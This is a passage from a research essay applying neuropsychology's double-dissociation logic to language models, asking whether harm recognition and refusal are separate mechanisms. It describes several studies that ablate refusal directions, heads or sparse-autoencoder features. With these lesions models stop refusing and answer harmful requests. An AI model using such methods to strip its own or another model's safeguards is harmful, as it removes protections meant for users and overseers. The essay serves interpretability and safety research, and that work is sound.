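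Bormann (2026), in *Both dissociations need to be considered*, replied that HS's problems with words were too severe and widespread for this explanation. If remembering a list requires access to the meanings of its words, she should have done worse than the other patients, but she did better. However, he now described the double dissociation as "the strongest evidence so far" for independent memory systems. Davies thinks a double dissociation can support this kind of claim, which is about which theory the evidence favours.

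Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, doubted that the two sides disagreed about much. Repeating a list of words is a memory task because the words are no longer there, and a language task because it involves words. Researchers could therefore describe the nine patients as having lost one aspect of memory or one aspect of language processing, and either description would fit the same scores. Similarly, if a lesion stops a language model from acting on signs of danger, one researcher might call the loss a failure of recognition and another a failure of refusal.

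### Glymour's doubts about discovering the architecture

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, the philosopher of science Clark Glymour (1994) asked whether any method could use the abilities that patients keep and lose to find the true organization of the mind, whatever it turned out to be, and not just shift the balance of evidence.

Glymour represented a theory of the mind as a diagram with arrows leading from inputs through internal modules to outputs. An injury deletes modules or arrows. He assumed that everyone starts with the same diagram, that a patient loses an ability if any path that ability normally uses is missing, and that every possible combination of injuries eventually turns up. A method of inferring the diagram succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one and keeps to it. Investigators may not know when this has happened, since the next patient might always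 show a new pattern.

Under these assumptions, studying patients can answer many questions about how mental abilities are organized. In a concrete version of one of Glymour's examples, heard words and written words both pass through a single central module on their way to speech and handwriting. This arrangement allows a person to repeat a word, write from dictation, read aloud and copy. A patient who can repeat and copy must have both inputs, both outputs and the central module intact, and so should also be able to read aloud. A patient who has lost only reading aloud would therefore rule out this arrangement. Some arrangements still can't be told apart, such as two that differ only by an extra module on a shared path.

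The prospects for identifying the architecture are much worse if partial damage to a module can remove some of the abilities that use it and leave others. Suppose that reading aloud makes the heaviest demands on the central module. Slight damage could then remove that ability alone, so the patient who seemed to rule out the diagram would no longer do so. Glymour concluded that the attempt to identify the architecture is "hopeless" unless investigators already know which abilities are the most demanding for each module.

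A double dissociation can also appear when two abilities depend on the same modules. Glymour imagined a system that needs the same two modules to name rectangles and to name ovals. Ovals demand more of the first module, so partial damage to it stops the system from naming ovals but not rectangles. Rectangles demand more of the second, so partial damage to that module stops the system from naming rectangles but not ovals. One could correctly infer from this double dissociation that there are two modules, but not that either ability can do without one of them. The example resembles a simpler case, the resource artifact, in which two tasks respond differently to damage in the same system.

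Glymour did not think cognitive neuropsychology was futile, but he thought its arguments would depend almost entirely on making a good case about how demanding each ability is. Davies replies that the field, like other sciences, needs evidence that can favour one theory over another, not a method guaranteed to find the true theory. This answers the demand for guaranteed discovery, but Glymour's practical advice still applies. How strongly a double dissociation favours separate systems depends on how often a single system would produce one, and researchers cannot estimate that without knowing something about the demands of the two tasks.

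### Two damaged copies of one language model

In a language model, two copies of the same network can take the place of the two patients. Researchers damage each copy in a different way and test both on the same harmful and harmless requests. The following pattern would be a double dissociation:

| | Harm recognition | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A, after one lesion | Impaired | Spared |
| Copy B, after a different lesion | Spared | Impaired |

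Each of the four cells compares a damaged copy with the undamaged model. Recognition is spared if the copy separates harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as the original does. Refusal is spared if the copy still declines harmful requests and still answers harmless ones, so a copy that refuses everything does not qualify. A crossover is a stricter test that also requires copy B to do better than copy A at recognition, and copy A to do better than copy B at refusal.

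An experiment has to fill all four cells. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, they impaired refusal, which fills the lower right cell. Testing whether the damaged models could still recognize harm requires a separate measurement. Without it, the lesion could have impaired both abilities, which would be an association.

Some of the premises are easier to defend for models than for patients. Warrington and Shallice had to compare KF with other people because nobody had tested him before his accident, but researchers can test a model before and after damaging it. They also know exactly what they removed, and they can check for general damage by testing unrelated abilities, as Arditi and colleagues did. The two copies of the model have the same parts in the same places, so the systems cannot have swapped locations, a possibility that weakened the evidence in Davies's example.

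The first premise is harder to defend. Repeating digits is a fairly direct test of short-term memory for spoken words, but harm recognition has no equally direct test. Recognition could wrongly look intact in copy B if a probe detected harm information that the model does not use. It could also wrongly look impaired in copy A if researchers scored refusals to answer as wrong answers.

Researchers studying language models can also choose their lesions, which neuropsychologists cannot. This lets them test a specific hypothesis, but it also lets them search for a pair of lesions that produces a double dissociation. Suppose a single mechanism produces a double dissociation in one pair of lesions out of 1,000, as in Davies's example. A team that tried 1,000 independent pairs would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one such pair. A report of that pair would then be weak evidence for separate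 mechanisms, unless the team had chosen the lesions in advance or confirmed the pattern on new requests.

Copy A would be more surprising than Copy B. If a model refuses because it recognizes harm, then recognition comes before refusal, just as the short-term store came before long-term memory in the modal model. Copy B has lost only the later step, like HM, whom the modal model could explain. Copy A has lost the earlier step but still refuses, like KF, whose intact long-term memory the modal model could not explain.

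## What damage should do if refusal depends on recognition

Copy A may be impossible even if recognition and refusal are separate mechanisms. A smoke detector and a sprinkler are separate devices, and either can break while the other still works. But if a fire can set off the sprinkler only through the detector, the sprinkler won't turn on when the detector is broken. An inspector who tests both devices only with smoke will therefore never find a building where the detector fails and the sprinkler still sprays. To find out whether the sprinkler itself works, the inspector has to turn it on another way, such as with a manual valve.

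Language models raise the same problem. If a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognizes the harm in them, destroying its ability to recognize harm will also stop those refusals. Judging harm and refusing harmful requests would then not doubly dissociate, but that would not be evidence that a single mechanism does both. Researchers need a third task that requires refusal but not harm recognition, such as refusing on other grounds. A model might decline to make a phone call because it has no way to make one, or decline to reveal its system prompt because its developer told it to keep the prompt private.

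### Four possible architectures

Call the part of a model that registers harm the recognizer, and the part that produces refusals the refuser. They could fit together in at least four ways:

- One shared mechanism. The same part judges harm and produces every refusal, so the recognizer and the refuser are one thing.
- Recognition feeding refusal. The recognizer passes its result to the refuser, which can also respond to other reasons for refusing.
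- Two parallel routes. The recognizer and the refuser each work directly from the request. The refuser might have learned which words and topics call for a refusal, without using the recognizer's result.
- Several detectors feeding a common refusal stage. One detector registers harm, another registers missing information, another registers tasks beyond the model's abilities, and all of them pass their results to the same refuser.

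Complete removal of one part should have these effects:

| Architecture | Part removed | Judging harm | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing on other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | The shared part | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Recognition feeding refusal | Recognizer | Lost | Lost | Spared |
| Recognition feeding refusal | Refuser | Spared | Lost | Lost |
| Two parallel routes | Recognizer | Lost | Spared | Spared |
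| Two parallel routes | Refuser | Spared | Lost | Lost |
| Several detectors, common refusal stage | Harm detector | Lost | Lost | Spared |
| Several detectors, common refusal stage | Refuser | Spared | Lost | Lost |

If refusal depends on recognition, damage should produce a double dissociation between judging harm and refusing on other grounds. Suppose a model gives each request a score for harm and a score for other reasons to refuse, adds them, and refuses if the total exceeds 1. A request for help with a poisoning scores 2 for harm and 0 for other reasons, while a request to make a phone call scores 0 and 2. Removing the recognizer sets every harm score to 0, so the model helps with the poisoning but still declines the phone call. Removing the refuser stops the total from having any effect, so the model declines neither request. The poisoning still scores 2 for harm, however, so the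 model can still report that it is harmful.

Refusals of harmful requests still show how the two parts connect. If refusal depends on recognition, these refusals stop when the recognizer is lost, but if the two work in parallel, they continue. Only the parallel architecture can produce copy A, the counterpart of KF, so such a copy would be evidence both that the mechanisms are separate and that refusal does not depend on recognition.

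The table gives the same predictions for the account in which recognition feeds refusal and the account in which several detectors share a refusal stage, because the second extends the first. A different lesion could distinguish them. If the model has a separate detector for tasks beyond its abilities, removing that detector should stop refusals of those tasks without affecting refusals of harmful requests.

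Real models may not match any row exactly. A refuser could take some information from the recognizer and some directly from the request. Removing the recognizer would then reduce refusals of harmful requests without eliminating them. Removing only part of the recognizer would have the same effect, even if refusal depended on it entirely. A shared mechanism might also handle only harm, so removing it would leave other refusals intact. Judging harm and refusing harmful requests would still fail together, so no lesion could impair those refusals without also impairing judgments of harm.

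### Evidence that recognition feeds refusal

Damaging harm information seems to reduce refusals. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that ablating a harm direction while a model wrote its answers lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from about 94% to about 60%. If recognition and refusal ran on separate, parallel routes, the ablation would not have changed the rate. The model may have kept refusing some requests because it had another route to refusal, or because some harm information survived the ablation.

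In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) followed the effect of such damage inside Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of seven categories of harm, they identified the features that contributed most to refusal. They classified the features that were on the list for every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features, and the others, which were specific to some categories, as harm features.

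Suppressing the harm features reduced activity in the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. As a control, suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

In another test, Yeo and colleagues held the refusal features at their original values while they changed the harm features. In Llama, changing the harm features then did little to stop refusals, which suggests that they affect refusal mainly through the refusal features. The change had more effect in Gemma, so harm features there may also influence refusal in some other way.

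These results are consistent with refusal depending on recognition, but only if the "harm features" actually represent harm. Yeo and colleagues drew all their candidates from the features closest to the refusal direction, and they did not test whether the damaged models could still judge harm. The features might instead be parts of the refusal mechanism that each respond to only one topic, such as drugs or violence.

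The order of events inside a model is weaker evidence that refusal depends on recognition. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model whose internal states for harmful and harmless requests differed most at layer 9. The change that accompanied refusal kept growing after that, and was about six times as large at layer 18 as at layer 11. This order would appear if recognition fed into refusal, but also if the two ran in parallel and refusal took longer to finish.

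Damaging the refusal mechanism is less useful for choosing between these architectures, because three of the four predict the same results. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the refusal direction from OLMo 3 ended its refusals but barely changed its moral judgments (a score of 0.73, compared with 0.75 before). This is mainly evidence against a single shared mechanism. *Knowing without Acting* goes further, reporting a "causal double dissociation" between recognition and refusal, but its evidence comes from adding a harm direction and removing a refusal direction, whereas a double dissociation requires two lesions.

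### Two grounds for refusal in Gemma

Khindkar and Povarova removed two sets of features from Gemma 2 9B, one set at a time, and measured refusals of both harmful requests and requests about the model itself (such as for its system prompt). To choose the features, they used ten prompts of each kind and ten neutral factual questions to rank a sparse autoencoder's features at layer 20, about halfway through the model. The "harm features" were the 250 whose activity rose most on harmful prompts compared with neutral ones. They chose 250 "self-reference features" in the same way. After each removal, they tested the model on 10 to 20 new prompts in each category.

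Matching refusal phrases gave these rates:

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

This pattern is a crossover. General damage is unlikely to explain it, because removing random features did not change the rates and the model never refused a neutral question.

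The percentages correspond to 11, 19 and 7 refusals out of only 20 prompts each, so a 95% confidence interval around 55% runs from roughly 34% to 74%. The differences between the rows are still large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

How the researchers counted refusals is a bigger problem. Khindkar and Povarova calculated intervals for the changes in their 0-to-5 compliance score, which a language model assigned, but not for the refusal rates:

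| Features removed | Requests | Change in compliance score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm features | Harmful | +0.85 | 0.30 to 1.50 |
| Harm features | Self-reference | +0.05 | −0.25 to 0.35 |
| Self-reference features | Self-reference | +0.20 | −0.15 to 0.55 |
| Self-reference features | Harmful | +0.05 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

Which lesion had the larger effect on its own category depends on the measure. By phrase matching, it was removing the self-reference features, with a drop of 65 percentage points on self-reference requests, compared with 45 on harmful requests after the harm features were removed. By the compliance score, removing the harm features had the larger effect, and the interval for the self-reference features includes zero. After the harm features were removed, 25% of answers to harmful requests were neither refusals nor deflections, compared with 10% of answers to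 self-reference requests after the self-reference features were removed.

The double dissociation is clear in the wording of the answers. In the content the model provided, there is good evidence only for a one-way dissociation, in which removing the harm features weakened refusals of harmful requests but not of self-reference requests. A single refusal mechanism could produce this result if refusals of self-reference requests are harder to disrupt.

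Even a clean double dissociation here would separate two grounds for refusing, not recognition from refusal, because both tasks are refusals. In the table of architectures, removing the harm features fills the cells for refusing harmful requests and refusing on other grounds. The results match the loss of a harm detector, but they would also match the loss of a refusal stage that served only harmful requests. Only losing the detector should make the model worse at judging harm. Khindkar and Povarova did not test the damaged model's judgments of harm, so their results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

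The content of the features does not settle the question either. Only three of the 15 top-ranked features in the harm set directly concerned harm, including one for illegal drug transactions. Others concerned biological procedures, programming or ordinary aspects of discourse. When Khindkar and Povarova instead raised the harm features to the level typical of harmful prompts, the model refused 8 of 50 neutral questions, while raising random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. In one refusal, the model withheld advice on learning Spanish because learning a language is "potentially dangerous". As with the steered model that called yoga dangerous, this explanation does not show that the model recognized any harm.

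### Separate circuits or a shared refusal stage

Khindkar and Povarova considered two explanations for their results. The model might have two separate circuits, each detecting one ground for refusal and producing its own refusals, or it might have two detectors that feed a shared refusal mechanism. They favoured separate circuits because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths. When they repeated the experiment at layer 9, removing harm features barely changed compliance with harmful requests (+0.05), but removing self-reference features raised compliance with self-reference requests by 0.35. Removing harm features had a large effect at layer 20 and still did at layer 31 (+0.75).

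This is weak evidence for separate circuits, because two detectors could produce their outputs at different depths and still feed the same refusal mechanism. The results at layer 31 seem to favour a shared mechanism. Removing the harm features there also raised compliance with self-reference requests by 0.65 (interval 0.05 to 1.35), nearly as much as it raised compliance with harmful ones. The top features at that layer concerned apologies and safety warnings, and Khindkar and Povarova concluded that the layer represents the production of refusal language rather than the type of request. If both kinds of refusal depend on this layer, they share a late stage.

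Joad and colleagues found signs of a shared stage in the same model. At each of three layers, they compared how often each of an autoencoder's 16,384 features was active before refusals and before answers to harmless requests. For each of their 11 kinds of non-compliance, they listed the 1,000 features with the largest difference. Any two lists from the same layer shared between 731 and 977 features, whereas two random lists would share about 61. Joad and colleagues describe a reusable core of refusal features, along with others specific to particular topics or styles of refusal.

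These features come from the token just before the answer begins, when the model may already have decided to refuse. Separate detectors could have acted earlier and fed into the shared core. The core is therefore evidence about the refusal stage but gives little evidence of how many detectors come before it.

The overlap may also make refusals look more alike than they are. Khindkar and Povarova's autoencoder at layer 20 has only about 91 features active at a time, so if Joad and colleagues' is similar, a list of 1,000 probably includes many features with little connection to refusal. If refusals depended mostly on a broad core at layer 20, removing the 250 features most associated with harmful requests should have damaged that core and weakened refusals of self-reference requests too. Khindkar and Povarova saw no sign of this at that layer. However, Joad and colleagues' 11 kinds did not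 include requests for a system prompt, and refusals of those may depend less on the core.

Ablation is a more direct test of whether refusals share a stage. Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma and tested the model on requests it had previously refused, 47 from each category. It still refused 0% to 15% of the requests in each category related to safety or content policy, and 34% to 45% in each unrelated category. If the direction had captured a stage common to all refusals, the rates should have fallen close to zero in every category. If it had belonged to a circuit used only for harm, the rates in the unrelated categories should have stayed close to 100%.

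The degree of sharing also seems to vary across models and tests. In a separate experiment, Joad and colleagues computed a direction from another set of harmful and harmless prompts. Removing it from Gemma reversed 96% of the refusals related to safety or content policy but only 25% of the others. In Qwen 7B, the figures were 92% and 76%. So a lesion that seems to disable refusal in general in one model may mostly disable harm-based refusals in another.

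For Gemma, a mixture of the two explanations is most plausible, in which some parts of the refusal mechanism probably serve many grounds for refusal and others serve only one or a few. Entirely separate circuits would not explain why a safety direction matters for more than half of the refusals unrelated to safety, or why the harm features at layer 31 affect self-reference requests, but a single common stage would not explain why so many of the other refusals survive.

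### The missing experiment

No study found so far reports every measurement in the table for a single model. The largest gaps are in the rows where researchers remove the recognizer. Khindkar and Povarova measured both kinds of refusal after removing harm features. Yeo and colleagues measured the effect on refusal features, but not refusals on other grounds. Joad and colleagues measured many kinds of refusal after removing refusal directions. None of these three studies measured judgments of harm.

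Khindkar and Povarova's experiment would need only a few additions to test whether refusal depends on recognition. After removing the harm features, researchers could ask the model whether each request could cause harm, and score refusals to answer separately from wrong answers. They could then remove a refusal direction from another copy of the model and repeat all three tasks. If recognition feeds refusal, we would expect a double dissociation, in which the first copy could no longer judge harm but still refused on other grounds, while the second could still judge harm but no longer refused on those grounds. If the first copy could still judge harm, the "harm features" would look more like a part of the refusal mechanism that handles only harmful requests.

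The choice of other grounds for refusal would matter. A request for a system prompt is not an ideal test, because a model might treat disclosing the prompt as a security risk, which is a kind of harm. Other requests are unsuitable because models rarely refuse them. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied mathematical and programming questions with no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°). In 11 models, a single direction distinguished these questions from answerable ones well (an average AUROC of 0.939), but explicit refusals were almost absent, so a lesion would have almost none to remove. Requests for something a text-only model cannot do, such as transcribing an audio file, would be better, provided the undamaged model reliably declines them.

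## Steering experiments and what the angle between two directions shows

Until someone runs that experiment, much of the case for separate mechanisms rests on steering, and on the finding that the harm direction and the refusal direction are nearly perpendicular. Steering adds something to a model's internal states, whereas a lesion takes something away, so the architectures make different predictions about it:

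| Architecture | Adding the harm direction changes | Adding the refusal direction changes |
|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | Judgment and refusal | Judgment and refusal |
| Recognition feeding refusal | Judgment and refusal | Refusal only |
| Two parallel routes | Judgment only | Refusal only |

Only the parallel routes would produce the steering counterpart of a double dissociation, in which each direction changes one ability and spares the other.

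### Two signals at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues found the pattern described earlier in chat models from three families: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The models' states grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by behaviour at the last token before the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens. At a token that carries harm recognition, harmful requests the model answered should be represented near harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests it refused near harmless requests it answered. Only the last token of the request met both conditions in every model. Since the models came from three families, this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

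The harm signal at this token could also be strong when the model complied. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts that had led models to answer harmful requests. A classifier that used only Qwen2's internal harm signal labelled 75% of these prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta trained to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 therefore had information about harm available when it failed to refuse, although the classifier's success doesn't show that Qwen2 was using it.

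Another result seems to match copy B, the damaged model that still recognizes harm but no longer refuses. Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal harm signal. But they add on their project page that the internal refusal signal barely changed either. If a model stops refusing while its refusal signal stays the same, that signal no longer controls whether it refuses. The harm signal could likewise have survived but stopped influencing the model's behaviour.

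### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token before the answer. Adding either one could make the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions had different effects.

To separate them, the researchers used the task described earlier, in which the model answers "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal words, because a model that recognizes harm should now produce a word of agreement. Zhao and colleagues' slides give these typical results:

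| Request | Direction added | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harm | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal | No | No |
| Harmful | Harm, reversed | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Refusal | Certainly | No |

Adding the harm direction to an ordinary harmless request makes a model refuse, but adding it in this task makes the model say "Certainly". A change in how the model judges the request would explain both effects. They are hard to explain as a preference for certain words, because a direction that simply promoted either refusal words or words of agreement would produce only one of them.

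This is also evidence against strictly parallel routes, in which adding the harm vector would change the model's judgment without making it refuse. It fits recognition feeding into refusal, provided the added vector affects the model as a naturally occurring harm signal does.

### "No" as a judgment and "No" as a word

Steering along the refusal direction left the model's answer to harmless requests at "No". Zhao and colleagues took this to mean that the model still judged the requests harmless. That follows only if the direction does not itself favour either answer. The plotted "refusal rate" was the rate of "No" answers, and the researchers think the direction mostly promotes refusal words, so it may favour "No".

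For harmful requests, adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which suggests that the direction favours "No". The more plausible explanation is that it pushed the model towards "No" strongly enough to override a judgment of harm. The alternative, that it made the model judge a dangerous request harmless, would contradict the claim that the direction leaves judgment alone. If the push was that strong, it would also have kept the answer to a harmless request at "No" even if the model had come to see the request as harmful.

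Suppose that a model answers "Certainly" when a total score is above zero and "No" when it is below. A judgment of harm contributes +3, a judgment that the request is harmless contributes −3, and the refusal direction adds −8 by promoting "No":

| Request | Judgment after steering | Total score | Answer | Answer with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless (unchanged) | −3 − 8 = −11 | No | Harmless |
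| Harmless | Harmful (reversed) | +3 − 8 = −5 | No | Harmful |
| Harmful | Harmful (unchanged) | +3 − 8 = −5 | No | Harmful |

The answer is the same in the first two rows, although the model's judgment changed in only one of them. The last column shows what would happen if the answers were labels that the refusal direction did not favour, such as the letters A and B. The judgment alone would then determine the answer, so the first two rows would differ.

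Researchers could run this version of the task with few changes. They would have A mean "could cause harm" in half the trials and B in the other half, in case steering favours one letter. They would also have to separately count refusals to answer, as Orgad and colleagues' work on damaged models showed. If the refusal direction changes only behaviour, the model should still choose the correct letter whenever it answers. If a single mechanism both judges harm and refuses, the model should start labelling harmless requests as harmful.

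Reversing the meanings of the original words would not be enough. If "No" meant that a request could cause harm, steering the model towards answering "No" would make it label harmless requests as harmful, and researchers could mistake that for a change in its judgment.

The published task therefore gives good evidence that the two directions have different effects, and that the harm direction does more than promote refusal words. It doesn't show that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, which is needed to rule out a shared mechanism.

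### Replication and random controls

Reblitz-Richardson tested the better-supported half of the argument in newer models. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the replies from Qwen2.5 14B and 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result did not hold up in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with a random direction of equal strength. In that test, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe", the opposite of the expected change.

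Any large enough vector can disturb a model's answers, so a random control is needed to show that an effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its size. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. Even in Qwen, about two-thirds of the replies did not change. The direction may have captured only part of what the model uses to judge harm, or the vector may have been too small to change its firmer judgments.

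Weak steering can also hide a real effect. Reblitz-Richardson earlier found no effect when steering with the raw difference between the average harmful and harmless states, and attributes this to the size of that vector. The failure in Llama therefore does not prove that its harm direction does not influence judgment. It also does not directly contradict Zhao and colleagues, who studied earlier Llama models.

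Strong steering has the opposite problem, because it can make different directions look alike. At the single strength used in their main results, Joad and colleagues found that directions for many kinds of refusal had nearly identical effects. When they varied the strength, refusal rates rose steeply and levelled off early with directions for safety and content policy, but rose more gradually with directions for missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities.

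The harm and refusal directions can both cause refusals, but this is therefore little evidence that they act in the same way. A better comparison would measure harm judgments and refusals at several steering strengths, with random directions as controls. Khindkar and Povarova used this design to study how harm steering changes the wording of refusals.

### Adding harm to ambiguous prompts

*Knowing without Acting* claims more than Zhao and colleagues do. Its "causal double dissociation" is supposed to show that changing a recognition axis, or direction, alters a model's understanding without triggering refusal, while removing a refusal axis disables refusal. The study lacks the second lesion that a double dissociation needs, and its results differ from this claim even when judged as steering experiments.

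The researchers wrote 100 prompts that had both a harmless and a harmful reading, half of them openings for stories and half requests for information. They added the recognition axis to the internal states of three models and recorded how often each model took the harmful reading. They then sorted those responses by what the model did. Converted from percentages to numbers of prompts, the results were:

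| Model | Harmful readings | Refused | Harmful content with a warning | Harmful content without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 69 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 90 | 6 | 0 |

Adding the recognition axis made Mistral refuse 93.2% of the prompts it classified as harmful and Qwen refuse 93.8%. Neither model had refused any of them before steering. This result is the opposite of the claimed dissociation, and it is what we would expect if recognition helps cause refusal. The paper itself calls the pattern "Defensive Coupling".

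The researchers counted refusals as harmful readings, so their measure of recognition may include refusals that the added vector triggered directly, without changing how the model understood the prompt. Only 6 of Qwen's 96 harmful readings came from responses that were not refusals. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the effect on Qwen and Mistral depended on recognition. A separate question about whether each prompt could cause harm would have helped.

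Llama comes closer to the claimed pattern. It refused only 9.5% of the prompts it read as harmful, and for the rest it produced harmful content with warnings. But many of these responses may have been dark stories, which there is little reason to refuse. In one example, a story about a beagle trying to control some raccoons became one about a snarling beast. The steered Llama did refuse when a prompt asked for practical advice on silencing someone. The reported refusal rate combines both kinds of prompt, so it may reflect what the prompts asked for more than a gap between recognition and refusal.

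Mistral and Qwen refused the same prompts, so the models seem to respond differently to the added vector. Llama may have a higher threshold for refusing, or its recognition axis may capture a grim tone more than a judgment that the request could cause harm. Either would produce these results without two independent mechanisms.

### A test with refusal switched off

The researchers also ran what they call a test of independence. They disabled the attention heads they had identified as critical to refusal, then added the recognition axis at strengths from 1 to 20. The answers became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. They took this as direct evidence that recognition and refusal are separate.

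However, when the refusal heads are disabled, the absence of refusals doesn't show whether recognizing harm normally causes them. If recognition causes refusal through those heads, strengthening the harm signal would produce no refusals while the heads are disabled, just as it would if recognition and refusal were unconnected.

The test rules out the possibility that a strong enough harm signal produces refusals without the disabled heads. This makes it harder to defend the most extreme version of a shared mechanism, in which harm recognition and refusal are the same signal throughout the model. But testing whether recognition triggers refusal in an intact model requires working heads. The heads were working in the experiment with ambiguous prompts, where Mistral and Qwen refused.

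The experiments on the refusal axis have the opposite gap, since they measured refusal but not recognition. Adding the axis to harmless requests from two datasets raised Llama's refusal rate from 0% to 96% on one and 64% on the other. The effect was much smaller in Mistral (42% and 6%) and Qwen (18% and 28%). The researchers inferred that refusal does not require harmful content, and the requests did not contain any. But they did not ask the steered models whether the requests could cause harm, so they could not tell whether the models now classified the requests as harmful.

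Removing the refusal axis led all three models to answer most harmful requests, but the researchers scored only the answers, not whether the models still recognized the harm. The study therefore includes no case where one ability changed and the other was measured independently.

### How small a cosine is by chance

The remaining argument is based on the angle between the two directions. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine of only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. *Knowing without Acting* reports that the cosine between its two axes was about −0.9 in early layers but approached the level for random vectors in deep layers, which it interprets as "structural decoupling". Others have begun to build on such findings with methods such as *HARC* (2026), which is meant to couple the two directions during training.

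A cosine means little without knowing how large it would be for unrelated directions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, common for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the calculation is short. Let one direction be the first coordinate axis. Its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is then that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/4,096 on average. The typical size of a coordinate is therefore

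√(1/4,096) = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

About one in 20 random pairs of directions would have a cosine above 0.03 or below -0.03. Reblitz-Richardson gives a chance value of 0.012 for OLMo 3, which matches the average absolute cosine for such pairs.

Almost any two directions in a large model are nearly perpendicular. We would expect a cosine near zero even if the directions were picked at random, so it is not a sign of any special organization. Zhao and colleagues' value of 0.1 is about six times the typical chance value for 4,096 dimensions, so the two directions would be slightly but detectably related if their model's states varied equally in every dimension.

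The way researchers compute two directions can also create a relationship between them. In *Knowing without Acting*, both axes depend on one shared measurement, which counts positively towards the recognition axis and negatively towards the refusal axis. This alone tends to push the cosine towards −1, so the strong opposition in early layers may come partly from the method. It also makes the low values in deep layers harder to interpret, because the negative relationship created by the method could cancel a real positive one. Comparing the axes with random vectors does not correct for this, because random vectors have no shared component.

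### The narrow channel before the answer

The calculation for 4,096 dimensions assumes that a model's states vary equally in all of them, and real states don't. Researchers often measure how many dimensions a set of states effectively uses with the participation ratio. They find the variance of the states along each of a set of perpendicular axes, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. Writing λ for these variances, the ratio is

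(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If four axes each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4, because the states vary equally along all four. If the variances are 9, 1, 0 and 0, the ratio is 10² / 82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis.

Reblitz-Richardson found 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the last marker before the answer, measured as participation ratios. In a space with 15 equal dimensions, the typical chance cosine is √(1/15), or about 0.26, which is 16 times the value for 4,096 dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimated chance more directly by comparing random directions that varied in the same pattern as the model's states. In the three models below, one random pair in 20 had a cosine above a threshold of 0.41 to 0.51. The corresponding threshold in the full space is about 0.03.

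Reblitz-Richardson then compared each model's refusal direction with a direction for moral judgment, calculated at the same token from states that came before approving and disapproving answers:

| Model | Effective dimensions | Cosine between refusal and moral judgment | Value that 5% of random pairs exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 14.7 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
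| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

All three cosines are below the threshold, so none is evidence that refusal and moral judgment are related. But they don't rule out a modest relationship, which would also fall below the threshold. Qwen's value of 0.32 is within the range expected by chance here, although it would be very large in the full space.

Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low cosines in OLMo and Llama as active separation, meaning that the directions are further apart than expected by chance. The values are weak evidence for this, because in a space with 15 equal dimensions, about 29% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10. For the same reason, a cosine of 0.10 is weak evidence that the directions are related.

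The narrow channel also makes a related test unreliable. This test measures how much of a direction lies within a set of directions, such as the three that Reblitz-Richardson used to represent moral content. In 4,096 equal dimensions, a random direction would typically have only √(3/4,096), or about 3%, of its length within a set of three. In the 14.7 effective dimensions of OLMo's channel, it would typically have √(3/14.7), or about 45%.

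Reblitz-Richardson checked the test on directions known to represent moral content. These directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below 0.557, the upper end of the range for random directions. Because the test failed to detect moral content there, a low score for refusal would not have shown that moral content was absent. The companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), describes this as one of several cases in which such measurements fail.

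### Directions from different tokens

Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, which is another reason the cosine between them is likely to be low. The model's states vary with the content of the request at its end, but only along a few dimensions at the markers before the answer. A difference of means can only point along dimensions in which the states at that token differ. If the states at the two tokens vary along mostly different dimensions, almost any direction from one token will be nearly perpendicular to almost any direction from the other.

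Two directions can be orthogonal even when one signal completely determines the other. Suppose a state has four numbers. At the end of the request, only the first two vary, and the first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. At the last marker, only the third and fourth vary. An attention head copies the first number from the request into the third number at the marker, and the model refuses exactly when that number is 1. The harm direction is then (1, 0, 0, 0) and the refusal direction is (0, 0, 1, 0). Their cosine is zero, even though the harm signal alone causes the refusal.

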